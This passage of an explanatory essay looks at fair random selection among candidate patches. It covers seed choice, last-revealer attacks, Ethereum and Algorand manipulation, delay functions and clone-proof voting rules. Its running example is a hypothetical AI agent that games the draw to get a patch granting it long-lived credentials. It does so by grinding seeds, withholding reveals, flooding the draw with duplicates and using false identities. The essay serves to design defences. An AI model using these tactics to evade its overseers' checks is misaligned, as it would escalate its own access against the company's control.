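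The organiser must freeze the list before the seed appears because the calculation uses the list's length. If the organiser strikes out number 22, Sloth, after seeing the lottery results, the program divides the first hash by 24, the remainder becomes 17, and the first seat goes to number 18, Longsuffering, instead of Lee. An organiser who could still add or remove names could try several changes and keep the one that gave the committee they preferred.

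Eastlake therefore recommends never changing the published numbering. If someone's eligibility is in doubt, the organiser leaves the name on the list. If the draw picks that person and they turn out to be ineligible, the organiser skips them and draws one more name. The organiser does not add anyone who complains after the deadline about being left off.

The company's draw is less fragile because each entry gets its own hash, so removing one entry leaves the order of the others unchanged. But the company still has to freeze its list before the seed is public, since anyone who could add an entry afterward could search for one that would win.

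In February 2003, the body that assigns internet names and numbers used the IETF's method to pick the prefix for domain names in non-Latin alphabets, so that nobody could stake a claim in advance. The IETF's *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (2023), a draft meant to replace Eastlake's document, notes that people have used similar or identical techniques for other selections.

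### Choosing a source for the seed

Once private search is ruled out, the easiest way to cheat is to influence the seed. Eastlake excludes any seed source that a reasonable person might think the IETF controls, such as attendance at its own meetings. Government lotteries are good sources because their operators take great care over randomness and timing, and because anyone who rigged one would almost certainly do it to win money, not to get onto a standards committee.

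Stock prices have worked badly in practice, though they look equally hard to control. Trading suspensions, mergers and changes in how exchanges report volumes have left organisers unsure which number to use, and an organiser who has to decide after the fact can steer the result. Eastlake advises against using many sources for the same reason. Three or four are enough, and each extra one raises the risk of a delay or cancellation that the rules didn't foresee.

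The source of randomness whose result comes last should also be the hardest to manipulate. If the results of two lotteries are already known and the final number comes from a horse race, someone with a little influence over the race can work out which committee each winning horse would produce.

The seed must have many possible values, or searching in advance becomes worthwhile again. Suppose the company rolls one die, and the agent seals its patch last, after seeing the other nine commitments. The agent can rank each variant under all six possible rolls and keep trying variants until one wins under every roll. That typically takes tens of millions of tries, which a laptop can do quickly. With a four-digit lottery number, the best of a million variants would win for about 1,140 of the 10,000 possible seeds, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary variant, so the agent's chance would rise from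 10 to 11.4 percent. Eastlake considers 40 random bits, or about a trillion possible values, always adequate for the committee. With that many values, the agent would gain a negligible advantage from searching.

If the company is worried only about the agent, it can use its own random-number generator, as long as the agent can't read or influence the generator. A public source such as a lottery is useful when customers or auditors also need assurance that no employee picked the seed, but waiting for an evening lottery would keep users locked out all day.

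### One contributor too many

When there is no single source that everyone trusts, several parties can each contribute a random number. They usually combine these with "exclusive or" (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the honest contributions combine to 0110 and the agent contributes 1011, the seed is 1101. One truly random contribution makes the whole seed random, provided the others don't depend on it.

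That condition fails if the agent contributes last and already knows the other numbers. If it can still choose its number, it can produce any seed it likes. The contributors can prevent this by committing to their numbers first and revealing them afterwards. The agent can then only reveal its number, which makes the seed 1101, or refuse, which leaves it at 0110. This is commonly called the last revealer attack, and Reynouard (2025) discusses it in *Pseudo-MDPs*.

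Two options may not sound like much, but they multiply. If the agent controls the last *t* contributions, it can reveal or withhold each of them, so it can choose among up to 2ᵗ seeds. Suppose each seed independently makes patch 7 win with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^(2ᵗ)

With nine independent entries on the list, *p* is 1/10.

| Contributions the agent controls | Seeds to choose from | Chance that patch 7 wins |
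|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 19% |
| 2 | 4 | 34% |
| 3 | 8 | 57% |
| 4 | 16 | 81% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% |

A company that asks ten copies of the same AI for random numbers, hoping ten sources are safer than one, could therefore give the agent almost complete control.

The simplest remedy is to generate the random number without the agent, since one trusted contribution is enough to make it random. If every entrant must contribute, the company can remove the patch of anyone who doesn't reveal their number. An agent that refuses then loses, unless another patch on the list would also serve its purpose.

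Another remedy, used in *Commit-Reveal²* (2025), is to randomise the order in which contributors reveal their numbers. Someone still reveals last, but nobody can count on being that person. Reynouard also lists threshold schemes, in which a large enough group of the other participants can reconstruct a number that its owner withholds.

### How Ethereum picks its proposers

Ethereum has run a draw of this type for years, with billions of dollars at risk. It divides time into 12-second slots and groups them into epochs of 32. A shared random value called RANDAO determines which validator may propose a block in each slot, and a validator's chance of being chosen is proportional to its deposit, or stake. The value at the end of one epoch determines the proposers for the epoch after next.

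Each block updates the value. Its proposer signs the current epoch number with a private key, and the software hashes the signature and combines it with the old value by XOR. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) points out that the signature scheme allows only one valid signature for a given key and message. A proposer therefore can't try different signatures until one gives a good result, as it could with different versions of a block. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can compute it in advance. The key fixes the validator's contribution before the epoch begins, so it serves as a commitment.

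A proposer can still skip its slot, and Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) explain when this helps. If an attacker holds slots 25 and 30 of an epoch and honest validators hold the last two, skipping achieves nothing, because the honest signatures later change the random value in a way the attacker can't predict. If the attacker holds slots 31 and 32, it can compute four possible outcomes before it acts, one for each combination of publishing and skipping.

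An attacker who skips a block loses the payment for it. In one of Reynouard's examples, an attacker gets two slots in a later epoch by publishing the last block and five by skipping it. Skipping is worthwhile in that case because the attacker gives up one block to gain three extra slots.

Alpturer and Weinberg computed the best strategy for every share of the stake, assuming that everyone else is honest and every block pays the same. The strategy accounts for effects beyond the next set of slots. For example, for an attacker with 20 percent of the stake, holding the last slot of the next epoch is worth an extra 0.90 of a block because it will give the attacker a choice, so the attacker should sometimes accept fewer slots to get it.

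| Share of the stake | Largest possible share of blocks |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.001% |
| 5% | 5.048% |
| 10% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% |
| 30% | 31.45% |
| 45% | 48.49% |

A rough calculation shows why the gains are so small. An attacker with 10 percent of the stake holds the last slot in one epoch out of ten. Skipping that slot gives it a second draw for the 32 slots of a later epoch. It expects 3.2 slots from either draw and loses one block by skipping, so it gains only if the second draw brings at least two more slots than the first. On average, this option is worth about half a block. Because the attacker has it in only a tenth of epochs, it adds about 0.05 blocks per epoch to the expected 3.2, which makes about 3.25, or 10.2 percent of all blocks.

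Like the thresholds for Bitcoin miners, these percentages don't apply to the company, because the agent needs to win only once. The agent may also go last every time, and it loses nothing by withholding unless the company imposes a penalty. One chance to withhold raises the validator's share from 10 to 10.2 percent, but it raises the agent's chance of winning from 10 to 19 percent.

Ethereum's records show no sign of large-scale manipulation. Alpturer and Weinberg examined more than 125,000 epochs, in which validators missed 0.95 percent of blocks on average, and found no significant increase in misses near the end of an epoch. By the rough calculation above, an attacker with 10 percent of the stake would skip the final slot in nearly 3 percent of epochs, which would stand out. An attacker with 1 percent would skip it in only about 0.03 percent of epochs, too few to detect from the averages.

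Someone with no stake in the result may still manipulate it for payment. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues wrote a program that runs on Ethereum and lets the holder of an epoch's final slots auction the choice of which blocks to publish and which to skip. The holder first reveals its contributions. Other validators then bid for the pattern they prefer, and the program pays the holder once the chain's records prove which pattern occurred. A company that relies on a disinterested outsider for its seed should allow for the possibility of somebody paying the outsider to withhold it.

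### Uneven rewards, longer epochs and penalties

Block rewards vary because proposers can earn extra by choosing which transactions to include and in what order. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) extended the analysis to these uneven rewards. In one model, 40 percent of a skipped block's reward passes to the next block, so an attacker who holds both slots loses less by skipping the first. In another, a proposer of five or more consecutive blocks earns a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks, which could happen if controlling those blocks let the proposer distort a price that other programs rely on.

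The table gives the attacker's largest possible gain over honest behaviour. The ranges reflect the limits of the researchers' approximation.

| Reward model | 10% of the stake | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every block pays the same | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| Part of a skipped reward passes on | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.1–5.2% |
| Bonus for five blocks in a row | 1.9% | 4.8% | 10.3–10.6% |

A bonus for long runs of blocks hardly matters to an attacker with 10 percent of the stake, who seldom gets such runs, but it more than doubles the gain for one with 30 percent. Alpturer and colleagues describe the bonus model as illustrative, since validators currently earn little from long runs. Still, the bonus makes Ethereum's problem more like the company's, where one outcome is worth far more to the agent than the rest.

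Longer epochs reduced the attacker's gain in every model tested, because the attacker can influence the draw only once per epoch. The company could get a similar benefit by using one seed for a whole week's faults, as long as it collects all the patches before drawing the seed. The agent would then have fewer chances to withhold a contribution, although each one would affect several draws.

Alpturer and colleagues also tested penalties for skipping slots near the end of an epoch. A number κ (kappa) sets how severe the penalties are. The penalty is 1.125κ for skipping only the last slot and about 0.14κ for skipping only the eighth from last. Skipping the last two brings a penalty of about 2.34κ, slightly more than twice the penalty for the last slot alone, because repeated misses are more suspicious. In each reward model, the researchers found a value of κ that made honest behaviour almost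 as profitable as the best manipulation for attackers with 5 to 10 percent of the stake. Larger attackers and more tempting rewards required higher penalties.

The penalty is small or zero early in an epoch, which protects people who run a single validator at home. They miss 1 or 2 percent of their slots by accident, and most of those misses come early. The company would punish accidents more harshly if it disqualified the patch of anyone who fails to reveal a number, because a developer whose internet connection fails at the wrong moment would also lose her place.

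### When each winner supplies the next seed

In the original design of Algorand, another blockchain, every account signs the current seed, and the hash of its signature is its credential. The account with the lowest credential, after an adjustment for how much money it holds, leads the round, and its credential becomes the seed for the next round. A participant can't grind this lowest-hash rule, because an account has only one credential per round and can only broadcast it or stay silent.

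An attacker can still gain by withholding credentials. Suppose it has spread its money over many accounts and finds that three of them have the three lowest credentials. It can win the round with any of the three. It can also work out how its accounts would do in the next round under each of the three possible seeds, and then broadcast only the credential that leads to the most favorable seed.

Ferreira, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Optimal Manipulations in Cryptographic Self-Selection Proof-of-Stake Protocols*, calculated how much an attacker could gain this way. An attacker with 10 percent of the money can lead 10.08 percent of rounds by looking one round ahead, and cannot lead more than 10.15 percent with any strategy. Earlier work had ruled out only figures above 21.12 percent.

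Both new figures assume that the attacker is so well connected that it sees every honest credential before deciding what to broadcast. An attacker who sees none of them can lead at most 10.09 percent of rounds. The difference is clearer when the attacker has 20 percent of the money. It can then lead at most 20.21 percent of rounds if it sees no honest credentials and at least 20.68 percent if it sees them all, which is more than three times the gain over its 20 percent share.

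Ferreira and colleagues suggest reducing this advantage by having participants commit to their credentials and leave a large deposit, which they get back only if they reveal the credentials. They also note that the live Algorand network seems to have changed its rule, so that one winning credential now sets the seeds for several rounds.

Hashing each winning patch to get the seed for the next fault would save the company effort in a similar way, but it would be much worse than Algorand's design because a patch, unlike a unique signature, can be written in many ways. The agent could submit a harmless patch for today's fault, worded so that if it won, tomorrow's seed would favour the patch the agent was already planning.

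### Making the seed slow to compute

The last contributor can choose between seeds only if it can compute them in time. A verifiable delay function is a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed it up. Anyone can check the answer quickly once it has been computed. The company could combine everyone's contributions as before, put the result through such a function, and use the output as the seed. The last contributor would then have to reveal or withhold its number without knowing which seed either choice would produce.

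The delay has to be long enough that an agent with a faster computer can't finish the calculation before contributions close. Suppose they close one minute after the agent learns the other numbers, and its hardware runs 2.5 times as fast as the company's. In that minute, the agent can do as much computation as the company's computer does in 150 seconds. If the calculation takes the company's computer longer than that, the agent has to choose its number without knowing the result.

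Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, arrive at far longer delays by asking when an attack stops being profitable. Their attacker earns a reward *V* by finishing the calculation before anyone else. It rents hardware that is δ times as fast as an honest participant's, at a cost of *c* dollars per second. If the delay is *T* seconds for an honest participant, the attack costs *cT*/δ. It therefore doesn't pay if:

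T ≥ δV / c

For Ethereum, Shang and Chen assume a speed advantage of 2.5, a rental price of $0.00046 per second, and a reward of $50, roughly what a proposer could typically earn in 2023 by arranging a block's transactions. The delay must be at least 3.1 days for that reward, and at least 629 days for a reward of $10,000. They conclude that delay functions can't protect a network with 12-second slots without other defences.

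This formula measures the value of learning the seed early, which could be useful to somebody who can still trade on it. It doesn't account for whether the attacker can still change the seed when the calculation finishes. If every patch and every contribution is already fixed, the agent gains nothing from early knowledge, so the company can rely on the much shorter delay.

### Drawing from a list that nobody has written

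A fair draw can't pick a patch that the agent left off the list. In 1986, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed how to single out one solution to a problem at random without listing the solutions. They add random conditions to the problem until, with luck, exactly one solution satisfies all of them. They wanted to prove that problems with only one solution aren't essentially easier to solve, but their method can also limit an untrusted solver's choice.

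To use it, the company would treat each possible patch as a row of 0s and 1s. For each condition, it would toss a coin for every position to decide whether that position counts. One more toss would decide whether the number of 1s in those positions must be odd or even. If the first and third positions count and the number must be even, 1011 passes because it has two 1s there, and 1001 fails because it has one.

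Any given patch passes a condition with probability 1/2. Whether it passes gives no information about any other single patch, because the two rows differ somewhere, and the coin toss for that position is equally likely to make their results match or differ. With *k* conditions, each patch therefore survives with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and any two both survive with probability 4⁻ᵏ. If *N* patches pass the original tests, then:

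P(exactly one survives) ≥ N·2⁻ᵏ − N(N − 1)·4⁻ᵏ

The first term is the average number of survivors, and the second accounts for rounds with more than one. Choosing *k* so that the average is between 1/4 and 1/2 makes the probability at least 3/16, or about 19 percent.

In the earlier case, a thousand patches are permitted and five of them extend the agent's credentials. With 11 conditions, each patch survives with probability 1/2,048, and exactly one survives in at least 25 percent of rounds. The agent can then submit that patch or nothing. There is no list, so the agent can't gain by leaving the other 995 patches off it. The chance that any of the five credential-extending patches survives a given round is at most 5/2,048, or 0.24 percent.

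But the agent can deny having found a solution. The denial is plausible because in many rounds no patch survives, and the company can't check the claim without solving the problem itself. If the company draws new conditions after every denial, the agent can wait for a round in which one of its favourites survives, which takes about 410 rounds on average.

The company can limit the damage by stopping after ten rounds, which caps the agent's chance of getting one of its five patches accepted at 2.4 percent, whatever strategy it uses. If the agent were honest and always able to find a surviving patch, it would have at least a 99 percent chance of finding one within ten rounds. Ten denials in a row would therefore be strong evidence that the agent was withholding solutions or couldn't find them, but the company's login page would still be broken.

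Choosing *k* is also hard because the company rarely knows how many permitted patches exist. If each row has *n* positions, the company can pick *k* at random from 2 to *n* + 1, but the guaranteed chance of isolating a single patch then falls to 3/(16*n*). The company shouldn't start with many conditions and remove one after each denial, because the agent would keep denying until so few conditions were left that one of its favourites passed.

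The method fails if the agent can change a solution's wording without changing what it does. For example, if the agent may add a comment to patch 7, each new comment gives the patch another 1/2,048 chance of passing all 11 conditions, so the agent needs about 2,048 tries on average. The conditions restrict the agent only when each solution can be written in exactly one way, as on a form with thirty yes-or-no settings and no room for comments.

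## Duplicate proposals and ways to merge them

A fair draw over entries favours whoever submits the most. Even with a late seed, an agent that enters *G* copies of patch 7 against *k* independent entries wins with probability *G*/(*G* + *k*), the same probability it gets by grinding. With 81 copies against nine developers' patches, the agent has a 90 percent chance of winning.

But these copies are all on the list, so the company can count them, limit them, charge for them or merge them.

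### Ethereum's equal-fee lottery

Ethereum unintentionally ran a lottery of this kind. Each transaction offers a gas price, which is the price per unit of computing work, and in 2020 miners decided the order of transactions within a block. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020) estimated that about 79 percent of miners sorted transactions by gas price, probably because they ran Geth, the most popular Ethereum software. Until the summer of 2020, Geth put transactions with equal gas prices in random order.

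Trading bots exploited this through a practice called backrunning. A large purchase on an automated exchange raises the price there, and whoever trades next can profit from the change. A bot that saw such a purchase waiting could offer exactly the same gas price, creating a tie. A single copy of the bot's transaction would then follow the purchase half the time. With *G* copies, at least one would follow it unless the purchase came last, so the bot's chance of success was *G*/(*G* + 1). Nine copies raised that chance from 50 to 90 percent, even with no other bot competing.

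Competition made the copying worse. Suppose a trade is worth $100, each copy costs $1 in fees, and a bot's chance of winning is its share of all the copies. If two bots each respond as well as possible to the other, both send 25 copies. Ten bots doing the same send nine each, so together they spend $90 on the $100 trade, and 89 of their 90 copies achieve nothing.

The researcher Philippe Castonguay estimated that backrunning bots had spent about $2.5 million on gas by 20 July 2020 and $7.1 million by 12 August, according to The Block's *'Backrunning' bots are driving up Ethereum transaction costs* (2020). That is roughly $200,000 a day between the two dates, although the totals include the copies that succeeded. In *Price of MEV*, Mazorra, Reynolds and Daza (2022) examined one bot and estimated that it used at least about seven times as much block space as it needed.

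On 29 July 2020, Geth's developers changed it to sort equal-price transactions by arrival time. The change had no effect until miners installed it, and Castonguay expected them to be slow to do so. Under the new rule, a bot needs to send only one copy of its transaction, because a transaction sent in response to a purchase will normally arrive after the purchase.

The new rule encouraged a different kind of duplication. *Transaction ordering*, an undated note on how Geth might sort transactions, explains that the rule rewards bots for reaching miners first, so their owners run many "nodes" that connect to as many other computers as possible, ignore incoming transactions and broadcast only their own. The note also considers breaking ties by hash, but then a bot would keep sending new versions as it found better hashes. Some designers still want to bring back random order, and Droll (2025),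 in *Permuting Transactions in Ethereum Blocks*, counts several recent proposals to shuffle the transactions in a block to make the system fairer.

### Clones in elections

Voting theorists call duplicates clones and have studied them for decades. When Nicolaus Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against Michelle. He also nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Tideman uses this story in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) to introduce a test that his classmates' voting rule fails.

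In his definition, two or more candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them or level with them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group or whether any particular outsider wins. For random tie-breaking, Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015) explain in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice* that a candidate and its added clones should share the chance of winning that the candidate had alone, and everybody else's chance should stay the same. By this standard, the agent's 81 copies should share the 10 percent that patch 7 had alone.

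Charlotte's nomination hurt the candidate she resembled by splitting her vote, but a clone helps its own side when ties are broken by a random draw. Suppose 50 voters approve only of A and 50 approve only of B, so a coin toss decides the winner. If a copy of A joins and A's supporters approve of both, all three candidates have 50 votes, and a draw with equal odds gives A's side a two-thirds chance of winning. Tideman's remedy is to pick a voter at random and drop the tied candidates that this voter doesn't approve of. A's side then wins half the time, however many copies it enters.

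Tideman also proposed ranked pairs, a voting rule whose ties need more care. It compares every two candidates head to head, then accepts the results in order from largest majority to smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. The candidate at the top of the resulting order wins.

Suppose three reviewers rank three patches.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | A | B | C |
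| Reviewer 2 | B | C | A |
| Reviewer 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two to one. The rule must reject whichever result comes last, so the tie-break between equal majorities decides the winner. If the company takes the three results in random order, each patch has a one in three chance of winning.

Now somebody enters A2, a copy of A, and every reviewer ranks it just below A. Five results now have a majority of two to one, because A and A2 both beat B and both lose to C. The company could consider these five results in 120 different orders. C wins in 60 of them, A in 38 and B in 22. C's chance of winning has risen from a third to a half, although no reviewer has changed their mind about A, B or C. An agent that wanted C to win could therefore gain by submitting a copy of A.

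Some of those orders accept A over B, B over C and C over A2, which puts two other patches between A and its copy. *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) introduces a tie-break that prevents this. The paper first disproves Tideman's earlier conjecture that ranked pairs was independent of clones, using an election with seven candidates and nine voters in which one candidate could win only if a copy of another was on the ballot. A rule for choosing among the tied winners wasn't enough, because the copy changed which candidates were tied.

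The repair uses one voter's ranking to order the tied results. Results involving that voter's favourite come first, starting with the favourite against the voter's second choice, and so on down the ranking. Reviewer 1's ranking gives the order A against B, A against C, then B against C. The rule accepts A over B and C over A, which together rule out B over C, so C wins. Reviewer 2's ranking makes A win, and reviewer 3's makes B win. Adding A2 changes none of these results, so if the company picks the reviewer at random, each original patch keeps its one-third chance of winning.

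Freeman and colleagues get the same protection by adding a tiny, normally distributed random amount to each ballot's weight and counting again. In the example, the reviewer whose ballot gains the most weight gets their first choice, with or without the copy.

All these repairs get their randomness from voters, and a proposer who adds candidates doesn't add voters. When ten patches tie at forty tests, the company has no voters. The nearest equivalent is the list of parties that submitted the patches.

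### One entry for each party

If the company allows each party one patch, the agent's chance against nine developers falls back to 10 percent. The company also doesn't need to compare patches to enforce this limit, so the agent gains nothing by disguising a copy.

The agent can respond by posing as several parties. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, note that people can easily create extra identities online. Mazorra and colleagues define a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no participant can earn more by pretending to be two. An equal draw with free identities can't meet that condition, because against *k* rivals an agent with one identity wins with probability 1/(*k* + 1) and an agent with two wins with probability 2/(*k* + 2), which is larger whenever *k* is at least 1. Against nine developers, a second account raises the agent's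 chance from 10 to 18 percent.

The company can prevent this if it knows everyone who may enter, by giving each employee one place and treating every copy of the same AI system as one party. It can't do this in an open contest on the internet, where it has no list of possible entrants. Even in a closed contest, it can't stop the agent from persuading a developer to submit the agent's patch as her own.

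The limit also forces an honest party with two good ideas to leave one out. The company can avoid this by first picking a party at random, as with the groups on the Australian ballot, and then picking one of that party's patches at random.

### Charging for entries

A fee makes each extra copy, or each false identity, cost something. Let *V* be the value of winning to the agent and *c* the fee. Another copy stops being worthwhile when the increase in the agent's chance no longer covers the fee, which happens at about:

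G = √(kV/c) − k

If winning is worth $1,000 to the agent and it faces nine independent entries, its best choices are:

| Fee per entry | Copies the agent enters | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 86 | 91% |
| $10 | 21 | 70% |
| $50 | 4 | 31% |
| $90 | 1 | 10% |
| More than $100 | 0 | 0% |

Small fees therefore do little to deter duplicates. Ethereum's bots kept sending copies even though they paid for every one that miners included. Large fees can deter honest proposers instead of the agent. If a developer earns a $500 bonus when her patch wins, a one-in-ten chance is worth $50 to her, so she won't pay a $60 fee to enter. The agent still would, and it would face fewer rivals.

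The company could make the first entry free and charge $100 for each one after that. A second copy raises the agent's chance by about eight percentage points, which is worth $82, so the agent would submit only one entry. But it could still get another free entry for each false identity it used.

A fee also has to take something from the agent that it wants to keep. If the company pays the agent's expenses, the company is only charging itself. The company also doesn't know how much the agent values thirty-day credentials, so it can't be sure any particular fee is high enough.

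### What a canonical form catches

The company can merge copies instead of discouraging them. A program rewrites each patch in canonical form, so that all the variants it recognises become the same text, and then keeps one entry for each text.

| What the agent varies | Example | Rule that removes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | "# version 17" | Delete comments |
| Spacing | "x=1" and "x = 1" | Apply one layout |
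| Names of temporary variables | "total" and "result" | Rename them v1, v2 and so on, in order of first use |
| Order of unrelated lines | Setting x before y, or y before x | Sort lines that don't affect one another |
| Ways of writing a number | "60*60" and "3600" | Do the arithmetic |

These rules work well against simple copying. The earlier patch, with two possible wordings in each of twenty places, had just over a million variants. If the rules cover all twenty places, those variants merge into one entry. If the rules miss five, 32 variants remain, and together they would still win 78 percent of draws against nine independent entries.

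The rules also can't safely allow a program to rename something that other programs refer to by name, or to swap two lines if one uses the other's result. The company should run its forty tests on the canonical text and install that same text, so that the tests can catch mistakes in the rewriting.

No set of rules can catch every pair of programs that behave alike. Suppose a program called SAME could always tell whether two programs behave alike. Then a program D could use SAME to compare D itself with a program that only prints 1. If SAME returns "alike", D prints 2. If SAME returns "different", D prints 1. SAME is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

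The company can merge the duplicates that its rules recognise and accept that they will miss some, or it can have the agent fill in a form with fixed settings instead of writing text.

The agent can also make copies that really do differ, which is a bigger problem. Patch 7 sets the credentials to last 2,592,000 seconds. The agent could submit a thousand patches with lifetimes from 2,592,000 to 2,592,999 seconds, or give each patch a slightly different error message. Even a perfect version of SAME would count these as different patches, and against nine independent entries, one of them would win 99 percent of the time.

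### Drawing a group first

The company might instead group patches by their important effects, draw a group at random, and then draw a patch from it. Freeman and colleagues describe a robot that can cross a shallow stream by putting on boots and wading, or by walking to a bridge. If its planner counts "left boot first" and "right boot first" as separate plans and gives each plan an equal chance, the robot will wade two times in three. If the planner first draws between wading and the bridge, the two are equally likely.

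*Cloning in Elections* (2014) describes a property of some voting methods, called composition consistency, that makes this kind of grouping unnecessary. With these methods, choosing the best project and then its best variant gives the same result as comparing all the variants of all the projects at once. A random draw that gives every entry an equal chance lacks this property, so the company has to form the groups itself.

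Grouping can backfire when honest parties agree. Suppose nine developers each submit a plain repair, all nine repairs behave identically, and the agent submits 81 versions of patch 7.

| What the company draws first | Chance of long-lived credentials |
|---|---|
| An entry | 81/90, or 90% |
| An exact effect, if all 81 lifetimes are the same | 1/2, or 50% |
| An exact effect, if all 81 lifetimes differ by a second or more | 81/82, or 99% |
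| A party | 1/10, or 10% |

When nine developers independently propose the same correct answer, merging proposals by effect counts them as one, so they lose influence to an agent that submits several variants of a wrong answer. Elections avoid this problem because nine voters who agree still cast nine votes. If the company knows who submitted each proposal, it should merge duplicates from the same party but count different parties separately. If it doesn't know, it must either count every copy, which lets a party add copies under false identities, or merge them all, which lets the agent benefit from the developers' agreement.

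### Who decides what counts as the same

The evidence may not settle where to draw the boundary of a group. Electowiki's *Independence of clone alternatives* gives an example with two ballots, one ranking the candidates A, B, C and the other C, B, A. A and B could be clones because neither ballot ranks C between them, but B and C could also be clones because neither ballot ranks A between them.

If the company draws a group first, the choice of boundary changes every candidate's prospects except B's.

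| Groups | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together, C alone | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A alone, B and C together | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Whoever sets the boundary after seeing the entries can therefore double A's chance. The company should finalize its grouping rule before anyone submits, and the agent should not help write it.

The agent can design its entries around a fixed merging rule. If the company merges patches whose credentials expire within a day of one another, the agent can space the expiry times slightly more than a day apart. Tideman's definition of clones is even easier to escape, because two candidates stop being clones if a single voter ranks a third candidate between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) studies candidates that only nearly meet the definition.

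The agent can also use the grouping rule to merge its rivals' patches. Suppose the company groups two patches together if they differ by at most ten lines, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Two developers' repairs differ by 16 lines, so they form separate groups, and patch 7 has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. The agent then submits a harmless patch, under another name if necessary, that differs from each repair by eight lines. This links the two repairs into one group and raises patch 7's chance to one half.

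The company could require every member of a group to be within ten lines of every other member. But the middle patch could then join either repair but not both, so the company would need another tie-breaking rule to place it.

Grouping by credential lifetime also requires measuring it, and a company that measures it can simply forbid patch 7. To look for effects that nobody thought to test, the company can run all the patches on the same wide range of inputs and compare what they do. If 81 patches behave one way and nine another, a developer can start by reading one patch from each group instead of all ninety.
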